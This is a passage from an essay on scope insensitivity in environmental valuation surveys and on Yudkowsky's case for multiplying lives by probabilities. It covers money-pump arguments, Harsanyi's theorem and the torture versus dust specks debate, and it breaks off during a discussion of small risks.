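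These people were plainly paying attention. But Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade point out that anyone who cares more about eagles than about white croaker would vote the same way, without considering the number of species. The harm also lasted much longer in one version. The study therefore passes the panel's test but shows little about how people respond when only the quantity changes, as it did in the bird survey.

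### How much response is enough

The NOAA panel warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage but did not say how much responsiveness would be adequate. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that a statistically significant difference may still be far too small. They found only three studies that allowed anyone to judge the size of the difference.

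Their preferred check is an adding-up test. If a household would pay $20 to clean up one lake and, having paid for that, another $5 to clean up a second, it should pay $25 for both. The test doesn't require payment to rise in proportion to the number of lakes, since the second can be worth much less than the first. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) divided a package of water improvements into parts and asked about each as an addition to the earlier ones. The amounts for the parts did not add up to the amount for the whole package.

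John Whitehead, an economist at Appalachian State University, thought the data were too poor to support that conclusion. In one part of the survey, fewer than half of the respondents would pay even the lowest price. In *They doth protest too much, methinks*, Whitehead (2024) estimates that people would pay $1,114 for the parts combined and anywhere from $234 to $2,062 for the whole, so the two amounts could be equal. But the range is wide enough that they could also differ greatly, so his reanalysis weakens the evidence of failure without showing that people's answers add up. Desvousges and his coauthors had accused him of 12 mistakes, and he admits one, a misuse of confidence intervals.

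A more basic difficulty with adding-up tests is that respondents have to imagine they already have the first lake and have paid for it. According to Carson, people also fail such tests with coffee and pizza, so a failure doesn't show a problem specific to surveys about nature.

The two sides also disagree about how many studies pass the simpler test. According to Whitehead, the 2012 review found that a little over a third passed and classed many others as "mixed", including one of his own that reported several versions of the analysis. He recalls that a referee on another paper dismissed that kind of checking as "nonsense", so he and his coauthor published a single version, which passed. If journals encourage researchers to report only one version, a count of published passes is less informative.

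Funding for the research was tied to the lawsuits. Exxon paid for the bird and wilderness studies, and Alaska paid for the survey of its own losses. NOAA funded the Los Angeles study as part of a damage assessment. A Chevron grant supported *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues, 1993). After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train, according to Whitehead, who consulted for the State of Florida on its damage claim. None of this refutes a result, but conclusions about whether the method works correspond rather well to who paid for the research.

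The newest meta-analysis gives another reason not to rely on a simple pass or fail. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) collected 120 data sets from 51 articles in which people answered yes or no to a stated price. In 22% of comparisons between prices, the share saying yes did not fall as it should have when the price rose. They also reran 52 comparisons between groups, not all of them about scope, and found that the statistical method partly determined whether a difference was significant.

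A better measure is scope elasticity, roughly the percentage by which payment rises when the amount of the good rises by 1%. *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) uses it to judge whether a response is plausible. An elasticity of 0 means a flat response and 1 means a proportional one. If the elasticity is *e*, multiplying the good by 100 multiplies payment by 100 to the power *e*.

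| Case | Scope elasticity | Payment for 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia bird survey | 0.02 | 1.1 times |
| Illinois drinking water survey | 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the smallest risk used | about 3 to 5 times |
| Remote ecosystems shown on video | 0.58 | about 14 times |
| Proportional response | 1 | 100 times |

The video figure comes from Chung (2025), who also tested virtual reality and got almost the same result, 0.59. In the virtual reality group, people who found the scene more realistic responded more to scope. Chung describes both figures as within the plausible range for environmental goods, although they are well short of proportional.

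### What a payment reveals about value

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three standards: that people respond to quantity at all, that they respond by an adequate amount, and that they respond in proportion. Consumer theory alone requires only the first. As Bishop (2018) states the hypothesis, the larger good should be worth at least as much as the smaller one, and exactly as much if the smaller one is already all that a person wants. Whether a response is adequate depends on judgment, or on extra assumptions about what people want and how they understood the question. The theory doesn't require a household to pay 100 times as much for 100 times as many birds, and few households could.

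Yudkowsky's argument does require proportion in how we value lives. He holds that each life saved counts for as much as the one before, but this leaves open how much money anyone should give.

Someone can give flat answers even if her values are proportional to the number of birds saved. Suppose she has $100 to give and thinks that saving 2,000 birds is worth more than anything else she could do with the money, so she offers all of it. She thinks that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as valuable, but she offers $100 again because that is all she has. To find out what she values, one would have to ask a question that doesn't depend on her budget, such as how many separate 2,000-bird programs she would accept in place of the one that saves 200,000. Because her values are proportional, she should refuse 99 programs and accept 101.

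Answers can be fairly flat even without a strict limit on what a person can pay. Each extra dollar is usually harder to give up than the last, because it has to come from something more important. Suppose the sacrifice grows with the square of the payment, so that giving twice as much hurts four times as much. A person who values birds in proportion to their number would then pay only ten times as much for a hundred times as many birds. Her scope elasticity would be 0.5, not far from Chung's figures.

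The answers to the bird survey are harder to defend this way. For values to rise a hundredfold while payments went from $80 to $88, the sacrifice would have to grow with about the 48th power of the payment. That amounts to a fixed budget, but Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade think the sums were too small for income to explain the result. People may still keep a small mental budget for good causes, though Baron and Greene's findings on compensation suggest that this doesn't fully explain the answers. Most of the shoppers probably took little notice of the number of birds.

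Even so, the size of a gift is poor evidence of the error that worries Yudkowsky. The woman with $100 makes no mistake by offering the same sum for each program. But if her $100 would decide which of the two went ahead, tossing a coin to choose between them would be a mistake by her own values.

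## The moral argument for multiplying

The woman with $100 would be wrong to toss a coin only because she already values birds in proportion to their number. Yudkowsky thinks everyone should value human lives that way, and that when a rescue might fail they should weight the lives by the chance that it works. Put as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. People's concern about a disaster does not keep pace with the number of victims.
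2. What one life is worth does not depend on how many other people exist.
3. Two lives are therefore worth exactly twice as much as one.
4. A chance of saving lives is worth the probability of success times the number of lives.
5. When lives are at stake, people have a duty to save as many as they can, and doing some good is not enough.

Anyone who accepts these premises should choose the rescue with the highest expected number of lives saved. Premises 2 to 5 are enough to support that conclusion. Premise 1 is meant to explain why it so often feels wrong.

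Premises 3 and 4 are the most demanding, and Yudkowsky accepted both in the list he wrote for Gowder in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He limits exact doubling to harms that affect different people and do not interact.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with the surveys and his own experience. In *One Life Against the World* he recalls turning a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment. The high lasted until the next morning and felt as good as a major scientific insight. If helping one person feels like that, saving a city can't feel a hundred thousand times better. So the fact that people's concern levels off after the first few deaths isn't evidence that the later deaths matter less. But this doesn't yet show that value rises in proportion to the number of lives saved.

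(Yudkowsky gets one survey wrong when he returns to this evidence in 2008. He puts the 57 wilderness areas in Ontario, though *Scope Insensitivity* correctly has them in four western US states and the polluted lakes in Ontario. His internet connection was down when he wrote the later post, which may be why. Nothing in the argument depends on it.)

### Why two lives should count twice

Exact doubling follows almost immediately from the second premise. Call the value of saving one person *v*. If a second person's life is worth just as much whether or not the first survives, saving both is worth 2*v*, and saving *n* people is worth *n* times *v*. The only other assumption is that everyone counts equally. Anyone who accepts that assumption but rejects exact doubling has to say that a life is worth less when more other people are alive. It would be strange to conclude that a drowning child matters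 less now than in 1900 because the world has several times as many people.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about happy children. He asks how adding seven more could make things worse if 1,329,342,410 of them are better than 1,329,342,409. This is a good argument against the view that extra people subtract value, but hardly anyone holds that view. It's more tempting to think that each further life adds slightly less value than the one before.

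His example about money comes closer to this target. Someone who spends $20 on each of five projects that save 5,000 lives apiece saves 25,000 people, but she would have done better to spend the $100 on a single project that saves 50,000. This is a problem for anyone who judges projects one at a time and is about equally pleased with 5,000 lives and 50,000. Someone who thinks the value of the total grows with, say, its square root can accept the example, because she still ranks 50,000 above 25,000. The case against diminishing value therefore depends on the second premise itself.

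That premise has an apparent exception, which Yudkowsky's restriction already excludes because it involves deaths that interact. Suppose the last 500 people on Earth are in danger, and 400 would be enough to repopulate it. The first 400 then matter both for themselves and for everyone who might descend from them, while the last 100 matter mostly for themselves. Exact doubling applies to what people are worth for their own sake, and anything else that depends on their survival has to be added separately.

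### The second child on the tracks

*One Life Against the World* opens with the old saying that saving a single life is like saving the whole world. Yudkowsky considers three reasons someone might take this literally. There may be a single duty to save what lives one can, which a person fulfills by saving either one life or the world. Someone who saves the world may not be six billion times as virtuous as someone who saves a stranger. Or a human life may already be so valuable that multiplying its value changes little.

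Yudkowsky replies with a story in which two deaf children are asleep on a railroad track as a train approaches. He is close enough to save them and drags one clear, then stops to sip a Diet Pepsi. When a bystander screams at him to do something, he answers that he has already done an "unimaginably" good deed and has no further motive to act.

The story is effective against the idea that a life is too valuable to multiply. It is less effective against the idea that people have a duty to save the lives they can, because a man who can easily reach the second child but stays where he is has plainly not fulfilled that duty. The story does show that the duty continues after one rescue.

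Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a philanthropist with $10 million. The philanthropist could fund research into a cure for a spectacular disease that affects a hundred people worldwide, or for a duller disease that kills 10% of the 100,000 people who have it. The research is equally likely to succeed in either case, but the first cure would save at most 100 people and the second would save 10,000. "We have a duty to maximize, not satisfice" (settle for what is good enough), he writes. He adds that anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as damned as any murderer.

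In both stories, the bigger rescue requires nothing extra of the rescuer. The man by the track is already standing there, and the philanthropist has already decided to part with the money. The stories support a conditional duty: whoever is going to make a certain effort should save as many people as that effort allows. They don't show how much effort people owe. Yudkowsky credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that anyone who looks down on the wasteful philanthropist should look down even more on people who could pay to save lives and don't. The comparison with murder also depends on the claim that letting someone die is as bad as killing them, which Yudkowsky doesn't argue for.

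### Four hundred lives for certain

In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky introduces a difference in risk by asking readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 500 = 450 lives, 50 more than the sure rescue. He reports that most people choose the sure rescue anyway, and he calls this foolish.

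He then describes the choice in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 do. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first option and 0.1 × 500 = 50 for the second. The difference is still 50 lives, but now most people take the gamble.

The example closely resembles a famous 1981 experiment by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. As the philosopher Michael Zhao recounts in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but when the description gave the number of deaths instead, a large majority chose the gamble. Both options in that experiment saved the same expected number of lives, whereas in Yudkowsky's version the certain option saves 50 fewer in expectation.

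Someone who changes their answer when the same options are described differently must be wrong at least once. But the switch doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a person who chose the sure rescue under both descriptions would be consistent.

People may also be answering two different questions. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo reports the psychologist David Mandel's argument that people read "400 are saved" as "at least 400 are saved". Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the wording made everyone's fate explicit. Yudkowsky's first wording doesn't mention the other 100 people.

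Yudkowsky's more direct argument is that a life is worth far more than anyone's comfort with a plan. That is surely right, but a person may choose the sure rescue because she thinks a one-in-ten chance of losing all 500 is a bad thing to impose on them, rather than to protect her own comfort.

### The Allais paradox and the money pump

For a more general argument, Yudkowsky turns to a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, changes the sums to make the arithmetic easier:

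| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Expected value | $24,000 | about $26,206 |
| Second choice | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |
| Expected value | $8,160 | $8,910 |

Most people choose A the first time and B the second, and many do so even when they face both choices together. Each answer seems reasonable by itself, because giving up certainty for a small risk of getting nothing feels like a real loss, while the difference between 34% and 33% seems negligible.

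But the second choice is just a 34% chance of getting to make the first. (34% of 33/34 is 33%.) Let *U*(*x*) be the utility of winning *x* dollars, on a scale where winning nothing counts as zero. A person who maximizes expected utility and takes the certain $24,000 must have

*U*(24,000) > 33/34 × *U*(27,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × *U*(24,000) > 0.33 × *U*(27,000),

which means she should also prefer A in the second choice. This holds whatever *U* is, so she can't explain the usual pattern by saying that the last $3,000 matters less to her than the first. The pattern breaks the axiom of independence. Roughly, this requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

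Allais took the pattern as a reason to doubt the axiom. Yudkowsky answers with a money pump, a series of trades that costs a person money and leaves her where she began. In his example, an operator rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05 he checks a switch. If it is set to A, he pays her $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $27,000 unless it shows 34.

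The switch starts at A, which before noon gives the player a 34% chance of $24,000. She would rather have a 33% chance of $27,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The die shows 12, which means A would now give her $24,000 for certain, so she pays another penny to move it back. She has spent two cents and the switch is at A again. *Zut Allais!* (2008), which Yudkowsky published the next day, replaces the dollars with lives, so people die if someone insists on moving the switch back and forth.

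This pump fails against a player who knows the rules, because she can foresee that she will move the switch back after noon and so has no reason to pay the first penny. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a design that avoids this problem. In a version adapted to Yudkowsky's game, the switch starts at B, and the player may move it to A for free at 12:05. Before noon, the operator offers to lock it at B for a penny. She knows that if she refuses and the game continues, she will move it to A. Refusing therefore gives her a 34% chance of $24,000, and she prefers a 33% chance of $27,000, even after paying a penny. So she pays, although she could have kept the switch at B for free by leaving it alone.

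Gustafsson doesn't think it would help her to resolve to leave it alone. If she still prefers A at 12:05, sticking to her plan means acting against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preference, the original preferences were the problem, which is what he set out to show. His argument assumes that only the options still open should matter to her at 12:05, and that the plan she made before noon gives her no reason to keep to it. People who think that plans and promises to oneself give some reason to keep them will reject this assumption, and much of the dispute about money pumps is over whether it is true.

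### A coherent person can still refuse the gamble

Gustafsson uses money-pump arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, although for one axiom, continuity, he has only something close to a money pump. Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. But even if the arguments work, the axioms don't determine which function that is.

Suppose a planner's utility is the cube root of the number of people saved. Saving 400 for certain gives her a utility of 7.37, while a 90% chance of saving 500 gives her 0.9 × 7.94 = 7.14, so she chooses the sure rescue. Describing the options in terms of deaths doesn't change her choice, because the outcomes are the same. She also chooses consistently in the Allais gambles with lives in place of dollars, and nobody can use a series of trades to drain her of money or lives. Her choices are consistent,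 but in Yudkowsky's view she has still made a mistake, because the sure rescue saves 50 fewer lives in expectation.

The planner might use the cube root for either of two reasons. She may believe that the five-hundredth life adds less than the first, and so reject premise 3. Or she may believe that all lives count the same but be wary of risk, and so accept premise 3 and reject premise 4. She would make the same choices in both cases. Utility in this theory is only a number that represents a person's preferences, as Zhao stresses, and it need not measure moral value. He quotes the philosopher Jamie Dreier, who thinks it misleading even to say that the theory tells people to maximize expected utility, because people who obey the axioms already do so and those who violate them have no utility function of this kind to maximize.

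Yudkowsky tends to treat these questions as one. He cites "coherence and uniqueness proofs" and concludes that when lives are at stake, the laws governing the best path are simple because they are math. But the same math would also allow utility to grow as the cube root of the number of lives saved. Yeo is more careful and derives risk neutrality from expected utility theory plus a separate assumption, that moral utility is a linear function of the lives saved. He finds this assumption especially plausible when several lives are at stake. *Feeling Moral* states it in a parenthesis, without argument.

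### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is much closer to what Yudkowsky needs, though he mentions it in neither *Feeling Moral* nor the reply to Gowder. It is about a planner who chooses on behalf of a fixed group of people. Harsanyi assumed that the planner's preferences and each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. He also assumed that the planner respects unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is she, and if some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, she prefers the first. He proved that she must then rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities.

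If each person's utility is 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and everyone has the same weight, then the sum of utilities is the number of survivors, and its expected value is the expected number of survivors. The theorem then implies that saving twice as many lives is exactly twice as good and that outcomes should be weighted by their probability, but it does not imply that value grows with the cube root of the number of lives saved.

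Yudkowsky's own example shows why. Suppose 500 people are in danger and the sure rescue has room for 400, chosen by lot. Each person has an 80% chance of living if the planner chooses the sure rescue and a 90% chance if she gambles. If they care only about their own survival, all 500 want her to gamble. Playing it safe lowers everyone's chance of living in order to avoid a bad total that none of them is asking her to avoid. I think this is a better argument for the gamble than anything in *Feeling Moral*.

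The argument weakens if everyone knows in advance who the 400 are. Under the gamble, they would go from certain survival to a 90% chance, and the other 100 would go from no chance to 90%. The group is no longer unanimous, so the choice depends on how much weight each person's interests get. With equal weights, the first group loses 40 expected lives and the second gains 90, for the same net gain of 50. But Harsanyi's assumptions don't make the weights equal. Equal weights also require a commitment to impartiality and a way to compare what survival is worth to different people.

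The assumption that the planner must obey the axioms has critics too. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that it leaves no room for fairness. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, giving it to the first saves one life, and so does tossing a coin to decide who gets it. A planner who adds up expected utilities has to be indifferent between the two options, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

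Another well-known objection, from Amartya Sen, is that numbers representing someone's choices between gambles may not measure how well off they are. This matters less when the only outcomes are living and dying, since a person who wants to live will always prefer the higher chance of living. The restriction to a fixed group is a more serious problem for the later use of the argument, because the theorem doesn't cover people who will be born only if humanity survives. By itself, it can't justify counting them.

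### Playing it safe with other people's lives

Even so, plenty of thoughtful people would take the sure rescue. Zhao offers several cases in which caution seems at least permissible. In one, an official can either save 400 people from a deadly disease for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all 1,000 who have it. In another, a contestant playing for charity has won $50,000, enough for 10,000 mosquito nets at $5 each. She can keep the money or risk it all on a $1 million question that she has a 10% chance of answering correctly. The gamble would buy 20,000 nets on average, and each net does as much good as the last, but most people wouldn't blame her for walking away.

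Yeo collects some reasons for caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak suggests that when we don't know how strangers feel about risk, we should choose cautiously on their behalf. This matters little when each person will either live or die, because a 90% chance of survival is better than 80% whatever one's attitude to risk. Ralph Keeney suggests that we may have a duty to guard against the worst outcome, such as everyone dying. This concerns the group as a whole, so the argument from unanimity doesn't address it directly. A cautious planner can reply that 500 deaths together are worse than 500 separate ones, but she must then explain whom they are worse for.

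Yeo also asked some participants to imagine captaining a ship in a storm, with 50 people to rescue from an island. They could attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving everyone, or save exactly 45 for certain and use a lottery to decide who was left behind. Others read about a toxic gas leak, and some in each group saw versions with a 10% chance instead of 90%. Participants said whether morality required the safe option, required the risky one or permitted either.

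The view that morality requires caution was the least popular in both stories. But about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, and the remaining answers were statistically compatible with an even three-way split. Both options also saved the same expected number of people, so the survey can't show how many participants would have accepted a lower expected number in exchange for certainty. It does suggest that not everyone, on reflection, thinks morality requires caution.

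The usual reply to the cautious is that gambles average out. If a hundred cities faced Zhao's disease, the safe policy would save 40,000 people and the risky one would save 50,000 on average. The risky policy would do worse only if it succeeded fewer than 40 times out of 100, which has a probability of about 1.8%. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes the tie at exactly 40.)

Yudkowsky calls the long run a "helpful intuition pump" and thinks the answer is the same for a single choice. A commenter on *Zut Allais!*, Lee, asked for a reason to believe that. Lee described a soda machine on a military base that had raised its price by sometimes failing to dispense a can. This was much the same as a higher price for soldiers who lived there, but not for someone passing through once.

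Zhao shares the worry. Many choices never recur, and a person who gives bad outcomes extra weight won't be reassured that they are unlikely. His version of the argument replaces repetitions of one choice with the many different risky choices that people face over a lifetime or collectively. If the risks are independent, the average advantage of the riskier policy grows in proportion to the number of choices, but the typical spread of results grows only with the square root of that number. In the disease example, the advantage is twice the spread after 100 choices and 20 times the spread after 10,000. With enough choices, anyone who isn't extraordinarily cautious will prefer always maximizing expected value. By "extraordinarily" he means something like preferring to lose $5 for certain rather than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10.

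This is persuasive for disease control and most charity. It fails if the risks all depend on a single event or if one choice is so large that it outweighs the rest, and Zhao excludes both cases. Human extinction is about as large a stake as there could be, and it can happen only once, so there is nothing to average over. Someone could therefore accept Zhao's policy for ordinary rescues and still want a separate argument for extinction. Caution might still favor trying to prevent extinction, since extinction would be so bad, but that depends on whether a person is cautious about what happens to the world or about whether her own effort will make a difference. Zhao also leaves aside choices that would violate someone's rights, including by exposing them to harm.

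Zhao's argument fits awkwardly with Gustafsson's. To get from a policy to a single choice, Zhao argues that people should stick to the policy they prefer over a lifetime even when they would rather play it safe this once. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments depend on rejecting that kind of resoluteness. A defender of multiplying can instead use the version about everyone's choices taken together, but then has to explain why a cautious person should choose as if she were setting policy for everybody.

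### Gowder's objection

Gowder complained that Yudkowsky had not argued for his utilitarian intuitions. According to Yudkowsky, Gowder also pointed out that people who choose the dust specks rely on intuition as much as utilitarians do.

In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky accepts that he relies on intuitions and denies that this is a problem, since "there is nothing else to argue from." He counts even the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" as an intuition. A person with no intuitions would be a rock, he writes, not an ideal philosopher. People also have intuitions about how to settle conflicts between their other intuitions, and he compares those who refuse to use them to a caveperson running in circles. He sees moral thinking as bringing all these intuitions into order. He argues that once people have seen enough evidence that their feelings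 ignore quantity, they should stop treating those feelings as insights into what lives are worth.

This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses every appeal to intuition, but Gowder's complaint was narrower. He asked why these intuitions should win, and Yudkowsky's main answer is that violating them leads to circular preferences and other kinds of incoherence. That is true of people who change their minds when the wording changes, but not of the planner with the cube root, who has thought about it, gives the same answer every time and still prefers the sure rescue.

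The argument is also somewhat circular. Yudkowsky says the brain doesn't multiply by eight, though "it ought to, normatively speaking." Someone who doubts that value rises with every additional life will not count this as an error. Few people have that doubt, and Yudkowsky needs only the modest intuition that more lives are better to show that the Georgia shoppers erred, if they really were indifferent to the number. To show that the planner erred, he needs the much stronger intuition that each life adds exactly as much as the last, and also a reason not to be cautious.

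His other answer distinguishes where we want to go from how we get there. He trusts intuitions about destinations more than intuitions about routes, because the experiments show that wording and framing easily disturb our choice of route. He says he cares about the journey when it comes to music, but when lives are at stake he multiplies, because saving them matters more than any "particular ritual in saving them." But a planner who dreads losing all 500 people has an intuition about the destination. And the person who wants to toss a coin for Diamond's single dose of medicine does care about the route, but the toss doesn't reduce the number of lives saved.

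## Torture versus dust specks

The rescues considered so far compared lives with lives, and the options differed only in how many they would save and with what probability. In October 2007, three months before he coined the slogan "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky asked his readers to compare harms of very different sizes.

He began *Torture vs. Dust Specks* by choosing a very bad thing, years of horrible torture, and the least bad thing that can happen to someone. For the latter he chose a speck of dust that irritates the eye so briefly and slightly that a person barely notices before blinking it away. He then asked whether the reader, who would suffer neither, would prefer that one person be tortured for fifty years "without hope or rest" or that 3^^^3 people each get a speck in the eye.

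The number is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, or about 7.6 trillion.
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7.6 trillion threes in which each three is raised to the power of everything above it.

A tower of three threes, 3^(3^3), is about 7.6 trillion. A tower of four is 3 to the power of 7.6 trillion, which has about 3.6 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. Yudkowsky estimated that writing out the tower of four would take 100 square kilometers of paper. The number in the thought experiment is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes.

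The comment *How bad is the torture option?* offers one reader's guess at how many specks would equal fifty years of torture, if specks add up at all. It assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and can distinguish twenty grades of discomfort, each twice as bad as the one below. The lowest grade is no discomfort, the next is a speck and the highest is torture. With two arithmetic errors corrected, the total is about 4 quadrillion specks, or half a million for everyone now alive. The assumptions are arbitrary, but the total could be off by a factor of a trillion trillion and still be far smaller than 3^^^3. Yudkowsky later told a reader of *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* that he had picked a number large enough to make math unnecessary.

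In the same exchange he recalled ruling out distant consequences such as car crashes in the original puzzle. The post doesn't mention them, though a speck that someone barely notices and blinks away hardly suggests a crash, and most of the debate has assumed no such consequences. He had also avoided killing anyone in the example because he expected somebody to point out that the victim might otherwise have lived forever.

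### The first thread

Yudkowsky ended the post by saying he thought the answer was obvious, but he didn't say what it was. When a puzzled commenter asked, he said he expected other people to find a different answer obvious and didn't want to influence them.

Most commenters chose the specks. Several rounded the harm of one speck down to zero, so any number of specks also added up to zero. Some thought that torture differs in kind from irritation, or that a burden shared equally is fairer than one that falls on a single person. Others argued about side effects, such as the car crashes that specks would surely cause among so many people. A few declined to answer because they didn't trust anyone's moral sense with numbers that large.

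After 26 comments, Hanson wrote that the obvious answer was torture, "all else equal," and that he was pretty sure Yudkowsky thought so too. He wondered what it implied about people's moral reasoning that nobody else had given this answer, though one commenter protested that two of them already had. Hanson later admitted he was disturbed that he and Yudkowsky seemed to be in the minority, but took some comfort in thinking they knew decision theory better than most. He suggested collecting statistics on who chose what and what expertise they had. One reader warned that the sample would be skewed, since people who knew Yudkowsky's writing well enough to guess his answer had less reason to comment, and torture was an unpopular choice to make in public.

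Yudkowsky asked those who chose the specks whether they would pay a single penny to prevent all 3^^^3 of them. Someone who counts a speck as nothing should keep the penny, and at least one commenter said he would. Others would pay, which means they gave the specks some weight. Yudkowsky asked those who chose torture whether they would still choose it if it meant a googolplex people in agony for a googolplex years. (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros.) Some said yes, as anyone who simply multiplies must, because even these numbers are negligible beside 3^^^3.

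Yudkowsky objected to people refusing to choose. A commenter called g asked whether it was disreputable to suspend judgment on a question that nobody needed to settle and that human brains handle badly. Yudkowsky said it was, and compared the dilemma to an input that crashes a program. A programmer has to fix the bug even if no user would ever type that input. The commenter replied that one can report a bug without choosing between torture and specks. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in another post the next day. MinibearRex's *Seq Rerun A Case Study of Motivated Continuation* includes a summary of that post's advice, which is to "grit your teeth and choose anyways" when every option is uncomfortable.

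Yudkowsky eventually wrote in the thread that Hanson was right and that the main instinct behind choosing specks was scope insensitivity. He doubted that anyone would have answered differently if he had added another arrow to the number. Another commenter objected to rounding the specks down to zero, because the speck stood for the least bad thing that is still bad. The commenter wrote that anyone who thought a speck too small to count should substitute something slightly worse, and would probably find the torture answer just as shocking.

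Yudkowsky's diagnosis of scope insensitivity is weaker than it looks. People who ignore numbers would give the same answer however many specks he added, but so would people who have thought about it and concluded that no number of specks is as bad as torture. One commenter objected, in roughly this way, that the charge of scope insensitivity presupposes that people are trying to add up the harms and failing. To persuade someone who refuses to add, Yudkowsky needed an argument that started from judgments they already accepted.

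### From torture to specks in small steps

A reader who posted as Recovering irrationalist proposed that, for any length of time between a millisecond and fifty years, torturing 10^1000 people for that long is worse than torturing one person for twice as long. Fifty years falls below a millisecond after only 41 halvings, and further steps of the same kind lead from there to dust specks. Yudkowsky called this a much stronger version of the arguments he would have used, and in January 2008 he built "Circular Altruism" around it.

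Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. Here is a short one, in which each step multiplies the number of victims by a million:

| Outcome | What each person suffers | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fifty years of torture | 1 |
| B | Forty years of torture | 1 million |
| C | One year of torture | 10^12 |
| D | One hour of torture | 10^18 |
| E | A day-long migraine | 10^24 |
| F | A stubbed toe | 10^30 |
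| G | A dust speck | 10^36 |

Almost everyone agrees that B is worse than A, since it involves 40 million years of torture instead of fifty. If each later option is also worse than the one before it, then G, the last, is worse than A. One person's torture would then be less bad than 10^36 specks, and 3^^^3 is vastly more than 10^36.

The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that every step up the table, from specks toward the single victim, is an improvement. The other is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

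Someone who accepts every step and still prefers G to A has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared this to driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, over and over, which may be fun but doesn't get you anywhere. Circular preferences also leave a person open to a money pump like the one he had described with the Allais gambles. She would pay a penny for each of the six improvements from G up to A, then a seventh to swap A for G, and end up with G again, seven cents poorer.

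The steps in the table are big, and a reader may well balk at the one from an hour of torture to a migraine. The usual response is to add more steps in between. In "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky started by comparing one person tortured for fifty years with a googol people tortured for one second less. He wrote that he would give up on anyone who wouldn't choose the single victim. Removing one second at a time covers the fifty years in about 1.6 billion steps. If each step multiplies the victims by a googol, the final number of people has about 158 billion digits. The fourth layer of 3^^^3 has 3.6 trillion digits, which leaves room for more than 30 billion further steps between a second of torture and a speck. A googolplex is smaller than 3^^^3 but still has room for vastly more steps than these, which is why he could use it in 2008.

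The argument for torture doesn't require two specks to be exactly twice as bad as one, so it assumes less than Yudkowsky's claim about lives does. A planner who scored specks by the cube root of their number would also choose torture, because the cube root of 3^^^3 is still enormous. To avoid that result, she would have to think that the total badness of specks approaches a limit as their number grows. Yudkowsky made this point in the first thread, where some readers had appealed to nonlinear totals. A curve that reduced 3^^^3 to a small number would have to be almost flat.

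In a later discussion, a reader called the argument a continuum fallacy, the mistake of reasoning that there are no heaps because adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. But one grain makes almost no difference, while each step in this argument adds an enormous number of victims. Someone who keeps transitivity and still chooses specks has to believe that one of the steps fails. In the version with seconds, that could mean that torturing a group of people for some length of time is worse than torturing a googol times as many people for one second less. She doesn't have to say what that length is. The existence of such a length is hard to believe, but for many people it is no harder to believe than the conclusion that the torture is better.

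Gowder, who took part in the first thread, was willing to reject either assumption. He saw no reason why moral judgments must be transitive. He also doubted the steps near the bottom, because lasting for some time is part of what makes something torture.

### Blinking, sneezing and other small risks

The other main argument starts from the way people treat danger. James Miller, another commenter in the first thread, asked readers to compare three things that might happen to them:

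- A speck of dust hits them in the eye.
- They blink just in time to keep it out.
- They face an extra 1 in 3^^^3 chance of fifty years of torture.

Most people would rather blink than get the speck. But a person with closed eyes is very slightly easier to kidnap, and Miller argued that even one extra blink raises the chance of capture by a sadist by more than 1 in 3^^^3. If people are right to accept that risk to avoid the speck, they should also accept the much smaller 1 in 3^^^3 risk of torture to avoid it.

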